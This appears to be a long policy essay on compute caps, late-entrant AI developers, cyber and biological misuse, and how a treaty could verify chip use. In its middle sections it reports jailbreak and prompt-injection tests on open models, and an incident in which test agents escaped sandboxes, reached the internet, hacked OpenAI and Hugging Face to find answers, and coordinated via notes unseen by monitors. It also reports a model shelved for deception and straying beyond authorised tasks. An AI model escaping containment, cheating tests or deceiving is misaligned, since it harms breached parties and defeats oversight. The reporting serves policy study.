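Cyberattacks did not increase as quickly as the models' abilities. Software makers issued record numbers of fixes over the summer, but in late September Martin could report no comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, as of 3 November, experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws companies were finding.

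Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency attributed the rise to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A hacking framework is software, often built to test a client's defences, that directs an AI model through the steps of an attack. The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's own servers. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

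The apparent change within three weeks may just reflect the time it takes to report and investigate incidents. The statements also measure different things. Attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses much faster without using newly discovered ones, and the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it saw attackers exploit was new.

The tests measure what particular models can do, and the NCSC's statement describes incidents that organisations reported. Linking the incidents to those abilities is a reasonable inference, since the agency named open models as a contributor. But it did not separate their effect from that of the frameworks or the resellers, and a reseller adds users without adding holders. Blaming the number of developers requires a further inference. Testing it would mean comparing periods in which similar models were available from different numbers of developers, which nobody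 has done. The events of 2026 are good evidence that dangerous abilities spread quickly after publication, but weak evidence that thirty developers would be much worse than five.

### Using the delay to build defences

If abilities spread this quickly, governments might do better to prepare for them than to try to contain them, as Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that terrorists may eventually get AI that helps them carry out catastrophic attacks, but thinks trying to keep it from them indefinitely would be ineffective and oppressive.

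Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government can track the largest training runs because few organisations can afford them. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level of capability, so the access effect brings it within more people's reach every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* argues that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

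Toner wants governments to build defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. They could lengthen it by delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the same interval a "critical period" and want leading developers to warn governments when it begins. Project Glasswing is probably the clearest example so far of using this interval to build defences.

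Bernardi and colleagues divide such measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or more costly to attempt, defence prevents an attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. For attacks on critical infrastructure, their examples include agreements to prosecute attackers across borders, AI tools that help defenders, and spare capacity with rapid repair plans. These measures work however many developers there are, whereas rules for developers have to cover a growing number of them. In 2024, by one estimate, 29 organisations had already trained a model with more compute than GPT-3.

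Toner acknowledges that if AI advances very fast, several new threats might arrive at once and the buffers might be too short. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because societies have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people. Her argument therefore does not cover the risk that late entrants will cause a catastrophic accident.

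### Defenders under a fixed ceiling

A compute cap would remove much of the time pressure that worries Toner. In December 2026, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that "unrelenting progress" in frontier models was changing the risk for every organisation. Suppose a new generation of freely available models arrives every six months, and each exposes flaws that take an organisation nine months to fix. After two years, four generations have created 36 months of work, and the organisation is a year behind. If a cap stops progress after the first generation, the organisation finishes in nine months.

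Attackers would still benefit from better algorithms, and cheaper computing would let them run more copies of the same model. But their models would improve more slowly than if training runs kept growing, so defenders would gain time.

Without a cap, defenders can use the newest restricted models against attackers who have older ones. Under a cap, attackers may have models as good as the defenders' best once followers reach the fixed ceiling. Pilz and colleagues expect that the outcome would then depend, apart from any advantage in computing power, on whether the capability naturally favours attack or defence.

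A cap also changes how Toner's distinction applies. At first, the ceiling is the frontier, which governments can watch because few developers can reach it. If the ceiling stays fixed, it becomes the kind of target she thinks governments cannot defend for long. A cap therefore strengthens the case for adaptation, because it gives defenders longer to prepare and makes the eventual spread of ceiling-level models more likely.

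### Cyberattack

Cybersecurity is the more promising case, because software makers can use the same ability as attackers to find flaws, and can then fix them for every user. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin). The agency believes that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen.

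In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a similar surge of repairs after "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that included flaws in the programming language PHP and the software platform GitLab. He expects the number of newly found flaws to level off, but only after a long time. A fixed ceiling would make that more likely, since a model of constant ability should find fewer new flaws in the same code over time. Developers keep writing new code, but they could check it with a model at the ceiling before releasing it.

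Installing the fixes is the slow part. The Record quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, urging organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their systems. Hospitals and power companies cannot restart their equipment whenever a fix appears, and some old devices will never get one. Another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that automated defences are not mature enough to rely on.

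The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and blames organisations that bought "tech on the cheap". Replacing such systems could easily take longer than the five months that followed the Mythos restriction. If the ceiling were fixed, the replacement would still be worth finishing after attackers had caught up, because the next generation of models would not make it obsolete. The danger would be greatest in the first year or two after ceiling-level models became widely available, so even a modest delay in publishing them would be valuable.

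### Biological weapons

Defence against biological weapons is much harder, because human bodies can't be patched like software. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein-prediction model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. A defender whose model was only as good as the attacker's would be in a worse position still. A vaccine also needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and faster AI progress doesn't speed these up much.

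A fixed ceiling would nevertheless give governments more time for slow, physical preparations. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing vaccines that each work against many pathogens. Masks and broad vaccines do not become obsolete when a new model appears, so their value depends less on stopping AI progress than the value of cyber defences does. A cap would help mainly by keeping attackers' models from improving while governments build these protections, which could take many years.

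The ability to help novices create known biological threats may already have spread too far for a future cap to contain. Toner cites OpenAI's assessment of its Deep Research tool, which found the company's models close to giving novices meaningful help with this. She concluded that the adaptation buffer for that capability had already begun.

Some of the relevant models are also far too small for a compute cap to cover. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed, and that similar biological design tools could help someone develop a weapon. A training run of that size would cost about $140 at the chip prices used earlier and use a hundredth of the compute at which MIRI's draft would begin to require permission. The cap would therefore hardly affect how many people could build such a tool. Screening DNA orders would be more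 useful here, since it applies whichever model the customer used to design the order.

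## Safety practice and regulatory capacity among late entrants

If late entrants take less care than the leading developers, each one adds more risk than an additional leading developer would. The closest evidence available comes from today's followers, which look less careful in the safety work that outsiders can see. But outsiders can't see some of the most important safety work, and one of the most serious AI accidents of 2026 happened at OpenAI, a leading developer.

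A careful developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities, builds safeguards against misuse, protects its weights from theft, reports its accidents, and publishes a policy on what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A company may do some of these well and others badly. Their importance also varies by developer. For example, a developer that publishes its weights no longer needs to protect them from theft.

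### Grades for nine companies

The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents and survey answers about nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted them under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the results. In the overall score, an A+ counts as 4.3 and an F as 0. The table shows four of the six domains.

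| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | D |
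| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The gap is very wide in risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities. The top three companies all document their tests and work with outside testers, while reviewers found little or nothing to assess from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. Those four also have no published safety framework, meaning a policy for managing severe risks, although the other five companies do.

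Being behind doesn't fully explain low grades, though. xAI, an American company, scored below two Chinese ones. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which the institute considers a leader in AI safety regulation. Even the leaders' grades are poor. No company had run trials to measure how much its assessed models help people cause harm, and reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development.

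An F for testing may mean that a company tests badly, or only that it publishes nothing about its tests. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell which. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return its survey, so the reviewers had less information about the companies that scored worst. The institute's own views also affect the grades. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey.

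The grades barely cover model-weight security, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. They also leave out Moonshot, which now makes the best open-weight model. Nobody has graded the universities, ministries and mid-sized firms that would be the late entrants under a low ceiling.

### Tests of the followers' models

Evaluators can test a model directly instead of relying on what its developer discloses. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's testing centre, downloaded the model and tried to misuse it. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). But it never refused ten other tasks, which involved building working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than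 other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

The testers also tried to hijack the model by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it was reading. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. Attacks that CAISI tailored to each model overcame GLM-5.2 more easily than the American models, but less easily than other open-weight models.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to Z.ai. CAISI tested the American models with all the protections used in their public versions, including separate programs that screen requests. It ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, without any screening that Z.ai may apply to customers, and it warns that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results. But the setup is realistic for a criminal who downloads the model. If anything, it understates the danger, because a criminal could also alter the weights to remove the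 model's refusals, which CAISI did not try.

In a joint British and American assessment, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. NIST reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability, so the assessment can't show whether Moonshot is less careful than its American rivals.

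Many of CAISI's published findings are about how capable models are rather than how careful their developers are. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In 2025, it found Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model when it was released. Neither finding shows how careful the developer was, since careful and careless developers alike may produce weak or strong models.

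CAISI also belongs to the US Commerce Department, which wants American companies to win. When the department released an evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may still be right, and CAISI describes its methods in some detail. But a government deciding whether to join a compute cap would have good reason to want another tester as well.

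### How Chinese developers decide what to release

Chinese companies mostly follow their government's rules instead of publishing policies of their own, and the Future of Life Institute believes that the grades of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect those rules. Chinese researchers have written more detailed policies. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It has "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, but companies don't have to follow it.

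Some companies have recently become more cautious about releases. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed releasing its weights. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a Concordia AI researcher, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay. Z.ai restricted the features most useful for attacks to approved security partners and published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in open-source software. It also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Baptista and Chen report the objection that these safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

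According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it aims not to publish weights that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". While the frontier is moving, this rule keeps published models behind the best private ones. Under a fixed compute cap it would restrict very little, because once the leaders had trained the best models the cap allows, hardly any permitted model could advance the frontier. A late entrant could then follow Moonshot's rule and still publish nearly everything it trained.

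### Accidents and near misses at the leading companies

In July 2026, some of the models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from the isolated computers used for the tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release.

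Some of the test problems may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks the escaped agents discussed with one another. Agents left each other notes in shared software, found a way onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers. A few noted that this was unethical and declined to take part.

OpenAI already had tools that would probably have limited the damage, but it was not using them on these tests. It applied weaker safeguards than its customers get and did not run its programs that monitor models' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, although it had improved those monitors with hindsight. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt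 with a related failure in early July did not realise what this meant, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off.

A day before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, it described another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Strict safeguards on American models made the clean-up harder. TechCentral.ie reports that Hugging Face could not use those models to analyse the attack because it would have had to give them large amounts of real attack code.

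OpenAI handled the aftermath considerably better. It disclosed its involvement the day after discovering it, paused part of its training, and published a long account in August, alongside an independent investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Outsiders can criticise the company in this much detail only because of those disclosures. If a secretive late entrant had the same accident, its public record might look cleaner than OpenAI's. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute faced a similar problem with DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. They knew of no case in which any of the three had retaliated against a whistleblower, but could not tell whether the companies had behaved well or cases had gone unreported.

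In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

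The GPT-6.1 decision suggests that the company was careful, since the tests found a problem and it accepted a delay. But one of the world's most experienced developers had still trained a model it didn't trust. A late entrant without good alignment tests could train a similar model and release it without noticing the problem.

Under a cap, late entrants would have the advantage of more time to learn from other developers' accidents. At present, followers reach a new level of capability within months, often before anyone understands its dangers. If the ceiling stayed fixed, a developer that reached it five years late could learn from the accidents others had in that time. It would still have to study those accidents and spend money on the fixes, and the leaders would have to keep publishing accounts as frank as OpenAI's.

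### Which governments can test and enforce

A government can make up for a careless developer if it can test models and act on the results. The United States has a capable testing body in CAISI, which it has renamed CAISSI, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body that works through voluntary agreements and standards. In May 2026, CAISI agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI (Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*).

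Other parts of the US government can compel companies. In June, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. The institute also lists frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois that are in force or due to take effect.

Britain's AISI can test frontier models, including foreign ones. The European Union's AI Act is in force and puts the Commission in charge of overseeing general-purpose models. China combines binding laws with local regulations and voluntary standards, and has a safety institute in Beijing. In October, China proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict AI tools that find vulnerabilities. The proposal was still a draft, but such rules could stop some open releases if officials treated published weights as an export.

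More countries now have safety institutes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but probably fewer governments could test a frontier model than have an institute. To assess GLM-5.2, CAISI needed its own servers with some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, as well as private tests on hacking and biology. Its report was dated about three weeks after the model's release. The assessment of Kimi K3 took a week, but it covered only hacking and relied mainly on two tests.

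Suppose thirty developers each release a ceiling-level model every three months, and a thorough assessment takes one team three weeks. Testing all 120 models a year would keep seven teams busy. A small country with a single developer would need only part of one team's time, but it would still have to find the experts and the hardware. It would also need other officials to investigate violations and order the developer to stop. If the late entrant were the government itself, building a model for its armed forces, its regulators might have little power over the project.

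The most prominent recent American commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his term for AI in general), signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

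Outside audits would be useful if they happen, particularly at xAI, given its grades. But the accord does little about late entrants, because every signatory is American and most are already at or near the frontier. Foreign regulators also can't copy the government's own review process without seeing it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates had asked Trump earlier that month to publish a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which was still confidential.

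### Raising late entrants to the leaders' standard

Suppose five leaders each have a 1% chance of a serious incident in any year, and 25 late entrants each have a 3% chance. If incidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99^5 × 0.97^25, or about 56%. These rates are invented but useful for comparing remedies. The table keeps the leaders at 1% and changes only the entrants.

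| Yearly risk of the 25 late entrants | Chance of at least one incident in a year |
|---|---|
| 3% each | 56% |
| 2% each | 43% |
| 1% for fifteen of them, 3% for the other ten | 40% |
| 1% each | 26% |
| 0.5% each | 16% |

Bringing every entrant up to the leaders' standard would cut the total risk by more than half. Halving the leaders' risk would cut the total only from 56% to 54%, so in this example money spent on safety would reduce the total much more if it went to the entrants. Even if every entrant met the leaders' standard, the total would still be about five times the risk from the leaders alone. To bring the total down to 10%, each entrant would have to lower its rate to about 0.22%, less than a quarter of the leaders' rate.

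The result depends on the leaders being safer than the entrants. If the leaders' true rate is also 3%, the total is 60%, and raising entrants to the leaders' standard would not lower it. The accidents of 2026 make that possibility hard to dismiss.

Sharing safety methods is the remedy that takes the least effort, because the leaders and the testing institutes have already done much of the work. NIST lists a guide from CAISSI on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's abilities, open for comment until February 2027. OpenAI's lessons from July would also be easy to pass on: monitoring internal tests as well as public products, rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible, and deciding in advance who can halt a run. None of this would do much to help a late entrant build a stronger model. Detailed methods for drawing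 out a model's most dangerous abilities are more sensitive, because a criminal could use them too.

Shared methods can also spread mistakes. OpenAI's agents escaped partly through unknown flaws in another company's software, and any developer that copied the test environment would have copied those flaws too. It would be safer to share the requirements and let developers meet them with different software.

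Protecting weights and testing for biological risks take people and equipment that many late entrants will lack, so written guidance won't be enough. The leaders have a selfish reason to help, because a ceiling-level model stolen from a careless developer endangers everyone. But China or Brazil might not trust the United States enough to give an unreleased model to a US Commerce Department testing centre or let American engineers inspect the model's security. A joint team from several countries would probably be more acceptable, and a treaty could give countries a reason to cooperate by requiring safety certification before they import AI chips.

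Common audits would be the best way to find out whether late entrants are less careful. If every developer near the ceiling had to give the same auditors the same access, observers could tell a poor result from a refusal to publish. The auditors would also need to be independent of the companies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered payment to their outside testers, so a treaty fund should probably pay auditors instead.

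The audits would have to begin well before release and cover leaders as well as entrants. OpenAI told the institute that its outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never going to be released, so an audit of finished products would have missed it.

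## What more developers do to verification

Under a compute cap, inspectors have to verify that nobody, including undeclared developers, has trained a model above the limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives them five jobs: finding existing AI chips, tracking new ones, gathering them in declared data centres, checking what their owners use them for, and watching for prohibited research. An extra developer adds a lot of work to some of these jobs and hardly any to others.

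| Job | Work grows mainly with | What one more developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | Unrecorded chips and small sites | Little, unless it holds unrecorded chips |
| Tracking new chips | Chip factories and deliveries | A few deliveries |
| Gathering chips in declared data centres | Sites and the states that host them | Nothing if it rents computing, at least one site if it builds |
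| Checking workloads | Chips, sites and training runs | Its training runs |
| Watching for prohibited research | Researchers and their employers | Its research staff |

### Finding the chips that already exist

MIRI's draft would give each state 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, including its location and, where possible, the chips' serial numbers. Governments would find these clusters using compulsory reports, sales records, satellite images, electricity data and interviews with technicians. They would start with clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and reach those with more than 100 by day 100. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take up to two years, well past the treaty's deadline.

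Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, concluded that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as a violation needs less computing. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. With 1,000, it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. With 100, it fits in a 12-metre container. They cite a program for spotting data centres in satellite images that found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Electricity records are not much better for finding small sites, since an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, about what 100 H100s need.

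For verification, the level of the ceiling matters more than the number of developers. At MIRI's assumed speeds, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so a run that broke MIRI's ceiling could fit in a building that satellites might miss. The same chips would need more than three years to reach a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, so anyone trying to break it would probably want at least 10,000 chips, which is about the cluster size that satellites can find.

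Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI hasn't definitively broken down the holdings of smaller owners. Some of the missing chips may belong to ordinary companies that nobody has looked into, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

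### Tracking new chips and gathering them together

New chips are easier to follow because few factories make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, three firms dominate the specialised memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and states would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved it again. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

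Thirty developers sharing the output of these factories would create more deliveries to approve than five would, but no more factories to watch. A late entrant that wanted its own chip industry would be a much bigger burden for verification than one that only wanted to train a model. The draft therefore presumes approval for chip sales to another member state, but would allow transfers of manufacturing equipment only if the United States and China both agreed.

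Once inspectors have found the chips, owners could keep them and use them remotely, but would have to house them in monitored facilities. Most clusters below 1,000 H100s would move into larger data centres. If a country still had too many sites to monitor, the treaty's technical body could make it consolidate further.

The number of sites depends on who owns the chips, and ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A university that rents a thousand chips from one of them to train a model gives inspectors another training run to check, but no new site. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends limits on selling chips directly to small buyers, who would be offered remote access instead.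 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that concentration also reduces the number of governments whose cooperation is essential.

Renting compute would suit commercial late entrants better than national ones. A government that wants a model for its armed forces is unlikely to train it in an American company's data centre. It would add a site to verify, probably one where foreign inspectors are unwelcome. MIRI's draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at such sites, though other states might then trust the results less.

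### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared data centre must check whether the operator's account of its work is true. Scher and Thiergart describe a method for this called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then has to show that the unverified chip time would not be enough for a prohibited run.

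A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours available in 30 days. If inspectors verify 99% of them, 7,200 remain unverified, enough for about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is far below a ceiling of 10^24. But 200 data centres of this size would have enough unverified time between them for five runs at the ceiling. Splitting one run across many sites is difficult, but the methods are improving, so inspectors would eventually have to add up the unverified time across all sites instead of clearing each one separately.

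Two recent proposals would make the register easier to verify. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) deals with inference, the running of a finished model. An inspector who knows the exact software and hardware settings can rerun a declared job and should get an identical output, so the operator cannot blame a mismatch on rounding errors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data going in and out of a cluster, for comparison with the operator's declarations. Neither method would reveal an undeclared data centre.

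*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. In a simplified version, a prohibited run uses a share q of all chips, and each of those chips holds evidence of it. The chance that s inspections all miss the run is (1 − q)^s. If the run uses 1,000 of 100,000 chips, 230 inspections give a 90% chance of catching it. If there are a million chips in total, the same chance of catching the run takes about 2,300 inspections.

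The number of developers does not appear in this formula, so it makes no difference whether five or thirty of them own the 100,000 chips, as long as the same inspectors sample from all the chips. Shavit recommends treating all owners as one large owner, since several might otherwise each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Assuming ten million chips worldwide, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10^25 FLOP with 90% probability. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Smaller runs are harder to catch, so a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would take roughly ten times as many inspectors. Older chips that cannot keep such records would also limit how small a run inspectors could reliably detect.

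Better chips could make additional sites and developers much easier to check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. The second processor could certify where the chip is, or that a training run stayed under a limit, without revealing the model. It could combine its reports with those from any number of other chips. Nobody has yet built a version that could withstand a determined government. Scher and colleagues expected in 2025 that sufficiently secure mechanisms would take another two to five years, and until then inspectors would need physical access.

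### False alarms

Even a very reliable monitoring system produces more false alarms as the number of sites grows. If each site has a 2% chance of a false alarm in any year, inspectors should expect 0.4 a year at 20 sites and 4 at 200. The chance of at least one in a year rises from 33% to 98%.

Each alarm also becomes less informative as the number of sites grows. Suppose one site is cheating and certain to trigger an alarm. Inspectors should expect about 1.4 alarms a year among 20 sites and about five among 200, with only one real alarm in either case. With 200 sites, they would have to investigate about four innocent operators to find the guilty one.

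A 2% yearly rate is a demanding standard. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a way to detect training with an electricity meter outside the operator's control. Training alternates about once a second between heavy calculation and communication among chips, which gives a data centre's power use a regular rhythm that inference usually lacks. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window. A year has about 105,000 such windows, so an inspector who reacted to every alarm would investigate each innocent site around a thousand times a year. Kimpson and colleagues also tried a stricter test that combined windows over a whole day, and it raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

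Detection may work less well in real data centres than in simulated ones. Kimpson and colleagues warn that some harmless work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, can have the same rhythm as training. Such work might set off the alarm every time. Inspectors could learn the harmless patterns at each facility, but they would have to repeat this at every new site.

The meter also detects training of any size, so on its own it can't distinguish a permitted run from a prohibited one. It is most useful at a data centre whose operator has declared no training. When a late entrant starts training at such a site, inspectors can no longer rely on detection alone and have to measure how much computing the run uses.

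Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could follow up suspicions with up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. That limit is more than enough to investigate four false alarms a year worldwide. A bigger problem is that the United States and China must both agree to each challenge inspection, so either could block one on its own territory.

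### How many states have to check one another

If every state checks every other state itself, n states need n(n − 1)/2 bilateral relationships. A common inspectorate needs only one relationship with each state. MIRI's draft combines the two approaches. A central technical body would collect declarations and coordinate inspections, while the United States and China would each also run independent verification. The table assumes those two would check each other and every other member.

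| States | Every pair checks each other | The US and China check everyone | One common inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 45 | 17 | 10 |
| 30 | 435 | 57 | 30 |

These numbers count states, so another developer in Shanghai wouldn't change them, but the first one in Brazil might turn a country with little to inspect into one that needs constant attention. A common inspectorate avoids most of the growth, but only if its members believe its findings. MIRI's draft would guarantee only the United States and China full access to the evidence. The other 28 states in the last row would have to trust the inspectorate's conclusions or pay for their own intelligence.

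More states also make disputes harder to settle. Barnett argues that an agreement is plausible today partly because the two leading AI powers could each bring their allies along. If important developers appeared in countries aligned with neither, negotiators would have to satisfy more governments to change an inspection rule.

### Watching researchers

The number of developers matters most directly for the ban on research into more efficient training. MIRI's draft proposes enforcing the ban by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

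The technical report for DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors. If 25 late entrants each assembled a team of about that size, they would employ about 5,000 more people and double the group that inspectors most need to watch. Some would come from existing companies, so the increase would be smaller. But late entrants would also teach frontier methods to people who had never used them, and those people could later take the knowledge to an undeclared project.

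Permitted training would help inspectors somewhat. Since runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved techniques, an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of prohibited research. More declared runs would give inspectors more chances to notice such a method.

Counting researchers will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at people would then be far less effective, because a small team with a capable model could make progress that once took hundreds of employees. Such progress would make the other verification jobs harder too. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, if inspectors had to register clusters of 16 chips now, they would have to register clusters of five in a year and clusters of two in two years.

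### When the permitted models are dangerous

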